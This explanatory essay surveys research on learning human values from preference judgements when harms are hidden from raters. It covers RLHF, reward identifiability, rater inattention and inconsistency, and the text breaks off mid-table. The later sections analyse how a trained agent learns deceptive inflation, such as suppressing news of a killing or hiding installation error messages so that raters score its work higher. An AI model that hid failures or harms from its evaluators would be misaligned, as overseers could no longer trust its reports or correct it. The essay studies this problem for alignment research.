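# Can human values be learned from preference judgements when harms are hidden?

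## What is learned from a ranking, and what the rater sees

Preference learning is a family of methods for giving an AI system a goal that is hard to write down. People compare outcomes, usually two at a time, and a program searches for a scoring rule that accounts for their choices. The best-known version, reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), then trains an AI to score well on that rule. Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, credits RLHF with much of ChatGPT's success. All these methods rely on people's ability to recognise a better outcome from evidence such as a picture, a written report or a recording, but some harms leave no trace in that evidence.

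The researcher John Wentworth (2020) illustrated the difficulty with a thought experiment in *The Pointers Problem*. An AI is trying to learn what a person values. Nobody can inspect an entire world, so the AI shows the person snapshots from several possible worlds and asks for a ranking. One world has an ongoing genocide in a country that gets little attention and another has no genocide, but their snapshots look much alike. The person ranks the two about equally, despite strongly preferring the second. Snapshots from a few other worlds, probably of news broadcasts, show mass graves, and the person ranks those worlds low. The person has therefore marked worlds down for graves shown on the news but not for killings that go unreported. An AI that fits these rankings accurately may conclude that people want mass killings to go unreported.

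The AI in the story has not yet learned that mass graves matter, so it has no reason to point them out, and the person answers honestly from the pictures. But someone who hates mass killing and someone who only hates hearing about it would give the same answers.

### State, estimate and evidence

The world state is everything that is true of an outcome, including what nobody sees. In the story, this includes the genocide. The observation is the evidence, here the photographs, shown to the rater, who is the person whose judgements the AI learns from. The rater's estimate is what they think the world is like after seeing the observation, and how good they think it is. A ranking expresses this estimate. A hidden harm is one that the rater would count against an outcome but does not detect in the observation.

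Carelessness is only one way for the estimate to miss the state. Wentworth points out that a smiling face may be a fixed grimace, and that even a perfect reasoner could not work out the position of every atom in a tree from a video of it. Most of what people care about has this character. The happiness of a stranger is a latent variable, a quantity that someone's model of the world contains and that they must infer, because they cannot observe it directly. (Whether every such variable corresponds to something real is a separate puzzle, which Wentworth raises with the example of a person who cares about the happiness of ghosts.)

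The main reason to think that values concern the state of the world, rather than a person's estimate of it, is that desires do. Someone whose friend vanished ten years ago may want the friend to be living happily somewhere. A forged letter saying so would not fulfil that desire, even if the person never discovered the forgery. *Desire-Fulfillment Theory* (Heathwood, 2014) describes a theory of well-being based on this feature of desire, in which people fare well when they get what they want, and badly when they want something to be the case and it is not. Believing that one has got it is not part of the definition. Robert Nozick's experience machine is a similar example. The imagined machine could give a user any experience, such as that of bringing about world peace, exactly as it would feel from the inside (Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, *The Experience Machine*). A person who declines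 to use it because they want actual peace has a preference about the state of the world.

*In Defense of Happiness* sets out the hedonist view that how well a life goes depends only on its experiences. A rater who holds this view has the same problem with the hidden genocide, because the pictures don't show the victims' experiences either.

People have to decide by their estimates of the outcomes. Wentworth models a person as an agent who maximises expected utility, and such an agent never needs to learn the actual utility of anything it does. But a person's estimates can be wrong, and the person would revise them on learning of deaths that had been hidden. An observer who sees only the person's choices can learn the estimates but not where they are wrong. Wentworth adds that choices also don't reveal how the person values things they cannot affect, such as the happiness of people they will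 never meet.

Instead of showing pictures, the AI could list actions it might take and have the person rank them, which removes the selective snapshots. Wentworth finds that this would work for an ideal reasoner with unlimited computing power and an accurate model of the world. But actual people cannot foresee all the effects of a complicated plan, and some plans may not fit their understanding of the world at all, as genetic engineering would not have fitted a premodern thinker's. Their ranking would again express an estimate, in this case a forecast of what each action would do.

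### From comparisons to a trained agent

*Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017) describes a simple form of the procedure, used to train simulated robots and Atari-playing agents without giving them the score. The program cuts an agent's behaviour into clips one or two seconds long. A rater watches two clips side by side and says whether the first is better, the second is better, they are equally good, or they can't be compared. The program discards answers of the last kind. It records a tie as half a vote for each clip, which pulls their estimated scores together.

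The next step is to fit a reward model, a function that scores outcomes to match the comparisons. In this experiment it was a set of neural networks whose averaged output scored each moment of behaviour, and a clip's score was the sum of those numbers. An ordinary reinforcement learning algorithm then adjusts the agent's policy, the rule it uses to choose actions, to collect more of the predicted reward. The new policy behaves differently, which yields new clips to compare, and comparison, model fitting and policy training all run at the same time. Raters took three to five seconds over an average answer, and a whole task needed between half an hour and five hours of human time. Their answers covered less than 1% of what the agent did, and the reward model supplied the scores for the rest.

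The rater and the reward model can work from different material. Here the raters watched short video clips, while the reward model received the agent's inputs and actions. A richer input lets the model distinguish situations that look identical on video, but its labels still come from raters who saw only the clips.

Developers use a similar method for language models. According to Lambert, they first train a model to follow instructions, then collect preferences between its answers and fit a reward model to them, and finally use reinforcement learning to make answers that the reward model scores highly more likely. The reward model is usually a language model with a small extra layer that turns a prompt and an answer into a single numerical score. RLHF is now one part of a longer process called post-training, which also includes reinforcement learning on tasks whose results a program can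 check.

Fitting a reward model requires some assumption about how a person's values produce their choices. The usual one goes by the name of Boltzmann or Bradley–Terry. Let s and s′ be two outcomes, each a sequence of world states, and let G(s) be the return of s, the total reward over the whole sequence (with later rewards sometimes discounted by a factor γ for each step). The probability that the rater prefers s to s′ is then

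P(s over s′) = 1 / (1 + exp(−β × (G(s) − G(s′))))

where β is a positive number that measures how consistently the rater picks the better outcome. With β = 1, two outcomes of equal return give a coin toss. A lead of 1 gives the better outcome a 73% chance of winning, and a lead of 3 gives it about 95%. Christiano and colleagues liken this to the Elo ratings of chess players, where the gap between two ratings predicts how often one player beats the other. Training runs the formula backwards. The program looks for the scores that make the rater's recorded choices most probable, which it does by minimising the negative logarithm of that probability, summed over all the comparisons.

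### What unlimited comparisons fix

*Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2022) examines how much such a procedure could learn from unlimited data of several kinds. The return is identifiable if unlimited data would determine it, apart from differences that change no decision. It is identifiable when the rater sees everything and chooses by the formula above.

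The argument is short. Put the same pair of outcomes to the rater again and again, and the share of wins settles at a probability p. Solving the formula for the returns gives

G(s) − G(s′) = (1/β) × ln(p / (1 − p))

so that, with β = 1, a preference of 88% to 12% means a gap of about 2. Repeat this for every pair and all the gaps are known. Set one outcome to zero, and the return of every other outcome follows. The choice of zero is arbitrary, which is why the result holds only up to an added constant, but the constant is harmless. An agent looks for the policy with the highest expected return, and adding 5 to every outcome adds 5 to every policy. If β is unknown the scale of the returns is open as well, and stretching them all by the same positive factor does not change which policy is best either.

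The reward for each step can still be undetermined. For any function Φ that assigns a number to each state, we can add γΦ(next state) − Φ(current state) to the reward of every step. In the discounted sum over a whole trajectory, these additions cancel except for −Φ(first state). If Φ has the same value at every possible starting state, all returns shift by the same constant, and no comparison between trajectories can reveal the change. Skalse and colleagues prove that the only other change such comparisons cannot reveal is to the rewards for steps the agent can never reach.

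The result needs a rater who makes mistakes, for a reason illustrated by an example in *Models of human preference for learning reward functions* (Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues, 2022). An agent can play safe and get 0, or take a gamble with an even chance of winning some amount or losing 10. The gamble is worth taking only if the win is larger than 10. A rater who never errs prefers the win to the safe result and the safe result to the loss, whether the win is 9 or 11, so we cannot tell from their answers which action is right. A Boltzmann rater errs occasionally, and less often when the gap is wider. With β = 1, they would prefer the safe result to a win of 9 about once in 8,100 comparisons, and to a win of 11 about once in 60,000. Unlimited data would distinguish the two cases, but the several hundred to several thousand comparisons that Christiano's raters made for each task would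 be far too few to do so reliably.

There are other gaps between the theorem and practice, even for a rater with a perfect view. Skalse and colleagues note that people are unlikely to follow the assumed model exactly. Christiano and colleagues had already adjusted it by supposing that a rater answers at random 10% of the time, because some mistakes do not go away however large the difference. Knox and colleagues show what goes wrong if the clips all have the same length. Adding a fixed amount to the reward of every step then changes no comparison, yet it can turn a task upside down: an agent that loses a point per step hurries to the goal, and one that gains a point per step avoids it. (Comparing whole trajectories of different lengths would expose the difference.)

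Knox and colleagues also doubt that people judge a clip by its total reward. They imagine one car speeding towards a brick wall it has not yet hit, and another that escapes a crash with a scrape. The first has lost nothing so far, so its total reward is higher, though most people would presumably prefer the second. Their alternative scores a clip by its regret, which is roughly how far the actions in it fall short of the best available. When they had online workers compare clips from a simple delivery game, regret predicted the choices better than total reward did. This is a serious objection to the standard formula, but it concerns how people choose when they know what happened, and Wentworth's rater does not know.

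Lang, Foote and colleagues (2024) observe in *When Your AIs Deceive You* that earlier theoretical analysis of RLHF assumed raters see outcomes in full. They note that ordinary use already violates this assumption, since people give ChatGPT's answers a thumbs up or down without seeing the online material it drew on. Suppose the rater still chooses by the formula and comparisons are still unlimited, but the rater has only an observation of each outcome. The number they attach to each outcome is then the return they expect given that observation. The win rates still yield exact gaps, but these are gaps between the returns the rater expects.

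## How a hidden harm comes to be ranked level with no harm

A rater may miss a harm because the evidence isn't in what they see or because they overlook it. Either way, raters will choose the harmful outcome about as often as an otherwise similar harmless one, and a program that fits scores to their comparisons will give the two outcomes nearly equal scores. The remedies differ, because looking more carefully helps only if the evidence is visible.

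### Missing evidence

Lang and colleagues write out the return that a rater expects from an observation. Let O(s) be the observation that outcome s produces, which other outcomes may produce as well, and let B(s | o) be the probability that the rater gives to outcome s after seeing observation o. The score of the observation is then

score(o) = Σ B(s | o) × G(s)

where the sum runs over all outcomes. These scores replace the true returns in the Boltzmann formula.

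Standard RLHF treats the score of the picture as the return of the outcome behind it. With unlimited comparisons, it learns

G_obs(s) = score(O(s))

up to an added constant. This is the apparent return. It depends on the outcome only through the observation, so two outcomes that produce the same observation have the same apparent return, however much their true returns differ. (The result assumes that a given outcome always produces the same observation.)

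A small version of Wentworth's story, with invented numbers, makes the error visible. There are three possible worlds. Peace is worth 10 to the rater, and a mass killing is worth −90 whether or not anyone reports it. Calm pictures fit both peace and hidden killing, and a rater who sees them believes that there is a 95% chance of peace and a 5% chance of hidden killing. The score of the calm pictures is therefore

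0.95 × 10 + 0.05 × (−90) = 9.5 − 4.5 = 5

Pictures of mass graves fit only reported killing, so they score −90.

| World | True value | What the rater sees | Learned value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Peace | 10 | Calm pictures | 5 |
| Hidden killing | −90 | Calm pictures | 5 |
| Reported killing | −90 | Mass graves | −90 |

Suppose that β, the consistency of the rater's choices, is 0.05. The rater prefers calm pictures to mass graves 99.1% of the time, and the program correctly calculates a gap in value of 95. When the rater compares calm pictures of peace with calm pictures of hidden killing, they choose each half the time, so the program calculates a gap of 0. If the rater had seen both worlds in full, they would have chosen peace 99.3% of the time. The learned value of peace is 5 too low, which matters little, but the learned value of hidden killing is 95 too high.

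The tie can arise even if the rater makes no mistake. If 5% of calm pictures come from countries with hidden killing, then 5 is the right average value for a calm picture. The error is giving that average to each world separately. A more suspicious rater would not break the tie. A rater who thought a calm picture equally likely to come from peace or hidden killing would score it at −40, and the learned values of both worlds would fall to −40. Only a difference in the pictures could break the tie. Even a reward model with access to secret records of the killing would fit the rater's answers best by scoring the two worlds equally.

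The average is also right only while the 5% figure is right, and an agent trained on the learned values can change how often calm pictures hide a killing. Lang and colleagues show that the average would stay right if the rater knew the agent's exact policy and reasoned perfectly about its effects, but they call this case unrealistic. Such a rater could judge a policy correctly without looking at any pictures.

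Lang and colleagues give a more everyday example. A software assistant installs a graphics driver and then tries to install CUDA, a package for running computations on the graphics card. The rater sees only the log. If the assistant suppresses error messages, the log shows only that the driver works, whether the CUDA installation failed or was never attempted. The user would prefer no attempt to a broken installation, but the rater has to give both the same score. Lang and colleagues add that in practice a log with such a gap might be thousands of lines long. The rater could then miss evidence of the failure even if the log contained it.

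### Evidence that is present but overlooked

Now suppose the pictures do differ, because one of the calm photographs has a strip of freshly dug earth in a corner. A rater with hundreds of pairs to judge might not look there, or might see the earth and think nothing of it. Xing (2026), in *Attention Limited Reward Learning*, models this kind of rater using rational inattention, the idea from economics that examining a choice takes effort, so people examine it only as far as seems worthwhile.

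The model concerns the log-odds of a choice, which is the quantity ln(p / (1 − p)) that turned win rates into gaps earlier. Log-odds of 0 mean a 50–50 split. In Xing's model,

log-odds = default + attention × true difference

The true difference is the gap between the values the rater would give the two options after considering everything relevant. It is multiplied by attention, a number that is zero or greater and can vary between comparisons. When attention is low, the rater responds only weakly even to a large difference. The default is a pull towards one option for reasons unrelated to the true difference, such as that option coming first or reading more fluently. With no default and the same attention in every comparison, the equation is the usual Boltzmann formula, with attention in place of β. The theory of rational inattention gives exactly this equation only under special conditions,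 and Xing uses it in other cases as a simplification.

A comparison can be "hard because close", when the options are nearly equal in value, or "hard because hidden", when one is much better but the rater would have to work to find out which. A true difference of 0.1 at attention 1 gives log-odds of 0.1, so the rater picks the better option 52.5% of the time. A true difference of 2 at attention 0.05 gives the same log-odds, and so does the difference of 100 between peace and hidden killing if the freshly dug earth raises attention to only 0.001. The usual method would give an estimated gap of 0.1 in all three cases.

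When there is no default, an exact 50–50 split can mean that the true difference is zero or that attention is zero. More labels of the same kind would measure the split more precisely, but they couldn't separate attention from the true difference, because the split depends only on the product of the two. If a million labels showed that the product was 0.100, the true difference could still be 0.1, with attention at 1, or 100, with attention at 0.001.

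Xing proves more generally that, for any values of the options and any levels of attention, there are defaults that make those values fit the observed choices perfectly. Each default can make up the difference between the formula and the data. A larger reward model or a prior belief about the values cannot fix this without some further restriction on attention and defaults. The proof does allow a separate default for every pair, which is a lot of freedom. Without defaults, the majority never favours the worse option, but the choices still don't determine how much better the preferred option is.

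Defaults can easily matter when attention is low. Suppose that a harmful answer is worse by 2, that attention is 0.05, and that the harmful answer's smoother prose gives it a default advantage of 0.5. The log-odds for the harmless answer are then 0.05 × 2 − 0.5 = −0.4, and the harmful answer wins about 60% of the time. A consistent taste for a certain format can also pass into the learned scores without any sign of a poor fit, because the reward model includes the taste in its score for each answer.

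### How many labels a hidden difference needs

More labels can help if we already know how attentive the rater is and that there is no default. Xing considers a simple task. One option is better than the other by δ, and we want to find out which one, with a probability of error of at most α. If β is attention, the number n of independent labels must satisfy

n ≥ 2(1 − 2α)² / (βδ × tanh(βδ/2))

tanh is the hyperbolic tangent, which nearly equals its input when the input is small. The denominator measures how much the probability of each answer depends on which option is better. When the denominator is small, a label is weak evidence about which option is better.

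Suppose the true difference in value is 2 and the permitted error is 5%. The numerator is then 2 × 0.9² = 1.62. At attention 1, the denominator is 2 × tanh(1), or about 1.52, so the minimum is about 1.06 labels. At attention 0.05, the denominator is 0.1 × tanh(0.05), or about 0.005, so the same difference in value requires at least about 324 labels. When attention is low, halving it roughly quadruples the minimum number of labels.

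These are minimums, and a simple majority vote needs more. To bring the error below 5%, it needs three labels at attention 1 and about 1,100 at attention 0.05. A project that collects one or even ten labels per pair will therefore learn almost nothing about a difference that raters barely notice.

If a rater pays no attention, no number of labels is enough, because the rater's answers do not depend on which option is better. The same is true when a rater compares two identical calm pictures, one of peace and one of a hidden killing. Closer attention could help the rater notice the freshly dug earth, but not a killing that the photographs do not show.

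### From correct majorities to a wrong ranking

So far, low attention on its own has at most shrunk a gap. When attention varies between pairs, it can also reverse the learned ranking, even if there are no defaults and the majority is right every time. Xing's example has three options, A, B and C, with true values 2, 1 and 0. With one choice of scale, the comparisons come out as follows.

| Comparison | True difference | Attention | Log-odds | Share choosing the better option |
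|---|---|---|---|---|
| A against B | 1 | 0.4 | 0.4 | 60% |
| A against C | 2 | 0.2 | 0.4 | 60% |
| B against C | 1 | 2 | 2 | 88% |

The usual method tries to give each option one score so that the differences between scores match the log-odds. No such scores exist here, because A leads B by 0.4 and B leads C by 2, so A should lead C by 2.4, but the observed lead is only 0.4. With equally many comparisons of each pair, the best-fitting scores are about 0.98 for A, 1.11 for B and 0 for C, which ranks B first.

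B scores well because raters easily see its advantage over C. A's advantage over C is larger, but it adds little to A's score because raters hardly notice it. If B is worse than A because of a harm that is hard to spot, the program has learned to rank the harmful option above A. More comparisons in the same proportions would only confirm this ranking, which is worse than a tie.

The example suggests a test, because log-odds that come from a single set of scores must add up consistently around any loop of comparisons. Xing applied this test to votes from Chatbot Arena, where people compare answers from two language models. The data contained 57,477 contests between 64 models. Xing dropped the ties (31% of the total) and kept pairs of models with at least 100 decisive votes, which left 15,001 votes on 74 pairs drawn from 32 models.

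Any finite set of votes will contain some inconsistency by chance, so Xing simulated the votes 2,000 times from the best-fitting scores. In the real data, the part of the log-odds that no set of scores can reproduce made up 4.2% of the total variation. In the simulations it averaged 2.5% and reached 4.2% in fewer than 1% of runs (p = 0.008). A single score per model therefore does not fully explain the votes.

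This is weak evidence that raters overlook things. Xing points out that the votes pool many people and prompts, which could produce the same inconsistency even if everyone paid full attention, for example if one group of voters cared mainly about code and another about style. The misfit is also small and depends on how ties are counted. When Xing counted each tie as half a win for both sides, as Christiano and colleagues had done, the result weakened to p = 0.06, and it was no longer significant when Xing also included pairs with few votes. This is a problem for the idea that raters overlook things, because people who don't notice a difference would be likely to declare a tie.

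Xing found more direct evidence of varying attention in an older experiment on perception. Twenty-five people made 31,854 judgements about which of two tilted bars was closer to a target angle. The experimenters had set the angles, so they knew how much closer one bar was than the other. The effect of this difference on people's choices varied by a factor of six from person to person, though some of that variation may be due to eyesight rather than attention. The choices contained almost no information about the size of the difference, but response times varied with it, from an average of 2.2 seconds when the bars were equally close to the target to 1.4 seconds when the difference was largest.

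Xing therefore recommends recording response times along with choices. These times might distinguish a true tie from a large difference that the rater is struggling to see. They seem less likely to reveal a harm that the rater never suspects, because the rater has no reason to slow down over something they haven't noticed. Judging bars is also a much simpler task than judging the consequences of a plan.

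### Raters who overlook, waver or disagree

In *Aligning to Illusions*, Wu (2026) tested how well people evaluating AI systems notice what is in front of them. Wu used a method from psychology called choice blindness, in which an experimenter secretly swaps the thing a person has chosen and asks them to explain their choice. Wu recruited 50 people through Prolific, a website for finding research participants. Each read 20 pairs of AI responses and picked the better one in each pair. For ten of the pairs, a second page asked them to justify their choice. Six of these pages displayed the response they had chosen, but four displayed the rejected one under the heading "You selected this response as the better one".

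Participants failed to report 91% of the 200 swaps, and 39 of the 50 reported none of theirs. One participant had chosen an explanation of why Lucifer is called the morning star that linked the name to Venus. The page then showed a rival answer that described Lucifer as a planet, and the participant praised it for giving "specific and accurate" information.

The 91% probably overstates how many people noticed nothing. A swap counted as detected only if the participant explicitly said that the response shown was not the one they had chosen. Complaints about its quality did not count. Some justifications fitted the original choice better than the response shown. When answers to a final questionnaire are included, 40% of participants showed some awareness of the swaps. The page also left out the other response, so participants could not compare the two again.

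Still, the experiment is evidence that people miss things in plain view. They failed to notice that a text did not match their earlier choice, which is different from missing a harm. The swap also came after the vote, so it could not have caused a wrong vote on that pair. To measure missed harms, researchers would have to plant a harm in a response and count how many raters vote for that response anyway.

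Wu also asked whether developers would notice if many of their labels were wrong. Developers often check a reward model by its pairwise accuracy, the share of new comparisons in which it gives the preferred response a higher score. Wu reversed some of the 160,800 training labels in HH-RLHF, a public dataset of comparisons from the AI company Anthropic, and then trained two reward models on them. Reversing 10% of the labels lowered accuracy by only 0.9 percentage points. With 30% reversed, the smaller model's accuracy was still above 61%. But the average gap between its scores for preferred and rejected responses had halved when 16% of the labels were reversed. The larger model's gap had halved at 33%.

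Reversing the labels on the closest 30% of pairs nearly destroyed what the reward models had learned, while reversing those on the clearest 30% left most of it intact. A hidden harm would tend to make a pair look close, so errors about hidden harms may do the most damage.

A hidden harm would in one respect be harder to catch than Wu's reversed labels. Wu left the 8,552 test labels unchanged, so the reward models could be checked against reliable labels. Developers usually get their test labels from the same kind of rater as their training labels. If both groups of raters saw calm pictures of a peaceful world and of a world with hidden killing, the test labels for that pair would be random too, and a reward model that scored the two worlds equally would do as well on them as any other.

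People can also change their judgement of a harm even when it is stated explicitly. In *Position*, Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) looked for this in PluriHarms, a dataset in which 100 people rated from 0 to 100 how harmful various requests to an AI would be. They chose three pairs of requests that they considered equivalent in meaning but different in wording. The same person's two ratings were within 15 points of each other in 70.8% of 281 cases, and more than 30 points apart in 16.7%. One person gave 100 to a request for steps to override a nuclear reactor's controls and ignore its alarms, but 0 to a request for a plan to increase a reactor's power while suppressing automatic shutdown.

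Ghafouri and colleagues interpret such swings as a sign that people form their judgements on the spot from whatever the wording brings to mind. Unstable judgement differs from missing a harm, but the two can be hard to tell apart in a single case. The person who gave the second reactor request a 0 may have read it as an engineering question and overlooked the words about automatic shutdown. The 16.7% should not be taken as a general rate, because it comes from only three pairs, which the researchers themselves judged to be equivalent.

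A second dataset, PRISM, avoids the question of equivalence because some people rated exactly the same exchange more than once. Ghafouri and colleagues found 44 cases in which someone's ratings of an identical exchange differed by at least 15 points. One person rated a chatbot's reply to "Hello" at 10, 50 and 100 on different occasions. The researchers judged that in 25 of the 44 cases the person probably had no real preference to report, and that in 14 they had weighed competing considerations differently each time. They put four down to mistakes such as careless reading. One of these was a reply that merely repeated the user's words, which the same person rated 1 and then 47. That looks like evidence the rater overlooked. (These cases were chosen for their inconsistency, so they illustrate its forms and not how common it is.)

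Unstable ratings need not cancel out. In PluriHarms, the more consistent half of the raters rated requests 13 points more harmful on average than the less consistent half did. Removing the most inconsistent raters changed the majority verdict on whether a request was harmful for 18.6% of requests. Part of this could come from the scale, since someone who rates everything near 100 has little room to be inconsistent. Ghafouri and colleagues leave open whether removing these raters would produce a better reward model.

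They also consider the objection that the raters were not paying attention. They reply that inconsistency remained among people who passed attention checks, and that it varied with the wording and type of request. Carelessness is therefore unlikely to explain all of it. This evidence does not rule out the narrower inattention in Xing's model, where a person reads carefully in general but misses the one detail that matters.

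Experts can also disagree widely when they rate responses. In *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback*, Jafari, Rust and colleagues (2026) asked three certified psychiatrists to rate 360 AI responses to invented messages from people with mental-health problems. The psychiatrists practised with the scales together for 90 minutes, then separately rated every response on eight factors, including empathy, correctness and the severity of potential harm. The intraclass correlation, which is roughly the share of the variation in ratings that comes from differences between the responses, ranged from 0.087 to 0.295 across the factors. Values under 0.40 conventionally count as poor agreement.

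The psychiatrists disagreed most about responses that risked reinforcing hallucinations or supporting suicide, somewhat less about self-harm, and least about responses to people with ADHD. The difference was modest but concerning, because agreement was among the lowest in cases where a mistake could be fatal. On a five-point scale, ratings were on average 0.60 points from the group's mean for suicide and 0.46 for ADHD.

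Interviews afterwards suggested that the psychiatrists had different standards. One wanted the AI to say outright that it was an AI and not a professional, and so gave 332 of the 360 responses a score of 2 on the factor for boundaries and disclaimers. Another was satisfied if a response suggested professional help and did not claim to be therapy. Both could see whether a response contained a disclaimer, but they disagreed about whether it needed one.

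People can be wrong about their own reasons, as Wu's participants were when they defended choices they had never made, but here the ratings support the explanation. In 163 of the 170 cases where the more lenient psychiatrist gave a response 4 for boundaries, the stricter one gave it 2, which is too consistent to be carelessness. The study had only three psychiatrists, all trained in the United States. Each rated each response only once, so Jafari and colleagues could not measure how consistently a psychiatrist would rate the same response on different days.

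A near-even split can also result from differing standards. If half of a group strongly prefers one response and the other half strongly prefers the other, the pooled votes will be about even, though nobody is indifferent and nobody has missed anything. A record of who cast each vote could reveal this disagreement, since each person's choices would lean heavily one way, but it would not reveal a harm that everyone had missed.

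The psychiatrists also said that the same response might help one patient and harm another, and that they could not see who would receive it. One remarked that telling someone they are doing fine may feel supportive now but delay treatment for years. Neither closer reading nor a shared standard would solve this problem, because these harms, some of which appear only later, could not be seen in the text.

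## What an agent does when its learned reward cannot register the harm

In the three-world example, the program learned values of 5 for peace, 5 for hidden killing and −90 for reported killing. Suppose an agent trained on these values faces a reported killing, which it can either stop or keep out of the news. Both actions raise the learned value by 95, from −90 to 5, so the agent will choose the one with the smaller penalty. If the penalty is 20 for stopping the killing and 1 for suppressing the news, and the rater sees these penalties, the totals are as follows.

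| Action | True value | Learned value |
|---|---|---|
| Do nothing | −90 | −90 |
| Stop the killing | −10 | −15 |
| Suppress the news | −91 | 4 |

The agent suppresses the news because that means a smaller loss than stopping the killing. It places no value on secrecy itself, and would have stopped the killing if that had meant the smaller loss. But if the killing is already hidden, ending it gains nothing, so the agent would not accept even a loss of 1 to end it. It would also avoid drawing attention to the killing, since a 10% chance of exposure lowers the expected learned value by 9.5. An agent in the peaceful world could even start a killing to avoid losing 1, if it was sure that nobody would find out.

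### Looking better than the truth, and proving the truth

Lang and colleagues generalise this story to any agent that sees the full world state and learns to maximise its average apparent return. For each outcome s, they define two errors:

overestimation(s) = max(0, G_obs(s) − G(s))

underestimation(s) = max(0, G(s) − G_obs(s))

For each outcome, at most one of the rater's two errors, overestimation and underestimation, is above zero. The rater in the example overestimates the value of hidden killing by 95, underestimates the value of peace by 5 and is right about reported killing. A policy's overestimation and underestimation errors are the averages of these errors over the outcomes it produces.

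Lang and colleagues then compare the trained policy with the truly best policy, which they use as a reference. The trained policy shows deceptive inflation if its average overestimation and apparent return are both higher than the reference policy's. It shows overjustification if its average underestimation and true return are both lower.

Scott Emmons, one of Lang's co-authors, used his childhood chores to explain the terms to Filan, the podcast's host, in *RLHF Problems with Scott Emmons*. A child who wants to go out and play might sweep the dirt under the couch, which is deceptive inflation. Or the child might carry the broom through the living room on every trip so that the parents can see the cleaning. This is overjustification, because the detour wastes time and the parents are trying to watch television.

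An agent can meet this definition of "deceptive" without any intent to deceive or any model of the rater's mind, for example by finding through trial and error that some action improves its ratings. Filan pointed out that the definition therefore depends on how the rater forms beliefs. If a robot opens a refrigerator and the rater somehow concludes that the robot has cleaned the house, the robot may count as deceptive. Emmons replied that the definition fits ordinary usage best when applied to a trained policy, because training would favour opening the refrigerator only if that improved the ratings.

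The choice of reference also matters, because if the truly best policy taught the rater a great deal, an agent that taught them less could count as deceptive. Emmons said the team had considered letting users of the definition supply their own reference, but decided this left too much room for a bad choice.

### Why a worse policy must do one or the other

The main theorem of Lang and colleagues applies when a given world state always produces the same observation. It compares a policy that maximizes apparent return, which is what standard RLHF aims for, with one that maximizes true return. If neither policy maximizes both returns, the RLHF policy must show deceptive inflation, overjustification or both.

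The proof is a piece of bookkeeping. For every outcome,

G_obs(s) − G(s) = overestimation(s) − underestimation(s)

because whichever error is above zero accounts for the whole gap. The same equation holds for a policy's averages. Now suppose that the RLHF policy is ahead of the truly best policy by a in apparent return and behind it by b in true return, with a and b both positive. The gap between appearance and truth is then larger for the RLHF policy by a + b. This can happen only if its overestimation is higher or its underestimation is lower. In the former case it shows deceptive inflation, since its apparent return is also higher. In the latter it shows overjustification, since its true return is also lower.

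In the opening example, suppressing the news scores 19 higher than stopping the killing in learned value but 81 lower in true value, so the two comparisons differ by 100. The rater's overestimation accounts for 95 of this, and the other 5 comes from the rater no longer underestimating peace. The definitions therefore class the suppression as both deceptive inflation and overjustification, though the agent has not justified anything and the underestimation disappeared only because there was no longer any peace to underestimate. So a policy can meet the definition of overjustification without telling the rater anything useful.

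The theorem shows that a policy can look better while being worse only if the rater's errors change in one of these two ways. It does not show that RLHF will go wrong, or by how much. If stopping the killing were as easy as suppressing the news, both actions would have the highest apparent return, the theorem would not apply, and training could settle on either.

This accounting does not depend on how the policy was selected. Emmons told Filan that he expected the same trade-off wherever a process maximises how good people believe the world to be. Filan added that people who pick whatever looks best to them would face it too. Lang and colleagues extend the theorem to direct preference optimisation, a popular method that trains a language model on people's choices without fitting a separate reward model. The method still maximises the implicit reward that best explains those choices. If the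 raters saw only observations, that reward yields the apparent return.

### Hiding an error message

The software assistant described earlier, which installs a graphics driver and may then try to install CUDA, shows how trusting a rater must be for hiding a failure to benefit the agent. Lang and colleagues give the driver a value of 1. A successful CUDA installation adds 10 and a failed one subtracts 5. Hiding the error message after a failure subtracts a further r, which represents how much the rater dislikes hidden failures. The totals are 11 for success, −4 for a visible failure, −4 − r for a hidden failure and 1 for stopping after the driver.

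A success appears in the log whether or not the assistant suppresses errors. As before, a log that mentions only the driver can mean a hidden failure or no attempt. Let h be the rater's suspicion, the probability they give to a hidden failure when they see this log. They will score the log at

(1 − h) × 1 + h × (−4 − r) = 1 − h(5 + r)

A log with an error message scores −4. Hiding the error therefore improves the score whenever

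h < 5 / (5 + r)

With r = 1, the threshold is about 83%. A rater who is 80% sure that the log conceals a failure will still score it slightly higher than an honest error message, because there is a 20% chance that nothing went wrong. A rater who dislikes hidden failures more will prefer the error message at a lower level of suspicion, so the threshold falls to 50% when r = 5 and to 20% when r = 20.

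Suppose CUDA installs successfully half the time, r is 1 and the rater's suspicion is 50%. Trying the installation and logging any error is best, with a true average value of 3.5. Hiding errors has a true average value of only 3 but an apparent value of 4.5, so the assistant learns to hide them. If the rater's suspicion were above 83%, the assistant would learn to log them.

Suspicion is less helpful when the installation is unlikely to work. If the chance of success is below one in three, the assistant should stop after installing the driver. These are the values for a 10% chance, again with r = 1.

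| Policy | True value | Apparent value, 50% suspicion | Apparent value, 90% suspicion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stop after the driver | 1 | −2 | −4.4 |
| Try CUDA, log errors | −2.5 | −2.5 | −2.5 |
| Try CUDA, hide errors | −3.4 | −0.7 | −2.86 |

The rater with 50% suspicion gets an assistant that hides errors, the worst of the three. The rater with 90% suspicion gets one that attempts an installation it should have left alone, because the rater prefers a visible failure to a log that might conceal one. This is overjustification, and it leaves the user 3.5 worse off.

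As long as CUDA has any chance of installing, no level of suspicion leads the assistant to stop, because attempting the installation with errors hidden produces the same log as stopping if it fails and a better log if it succeeds.

Lang and colleagues checked the threshold in a small simulation. They fitted a reward model to a simulated rater's choices and calculated the best policy for that model, varying r and the rater's suspicion. With a 50% chance of success, the policy switched between hiding and logging errors exactly where the formula predicted.

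### Paying to be believed

In their other example, the assistant has installed the programming language Python and can then install NumPy, a package for numerical work. This time, a successful installation leaves no message by default, while a failure produces an error. The assistant can also switch on verbose logging, which records a success but fills the log with text that the rater would prefer not to see. Counted from the point where Python is installed, a quiet success is worth 5, a verbose success 5 − r, a failure −1 and skipping NumPy 0.

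If NumPy does not appear in the log, the rater cannot tell whether the assistant installed it quietly or skipped it. Let t be the rater's trust, the probability they assign to a quiet success. The log then scores 5t. With a 50% chance of success and r = 1, the policies compare as follows.

| Policy | True value | Apparent value, 10% trust | Apparent value, 90% trust |
|---|---|---|---|
| Install quietly | 2 | −0.25 | 1.75 |
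| Install with verbose logging | 1.5 | 1.5 | 1.5 |
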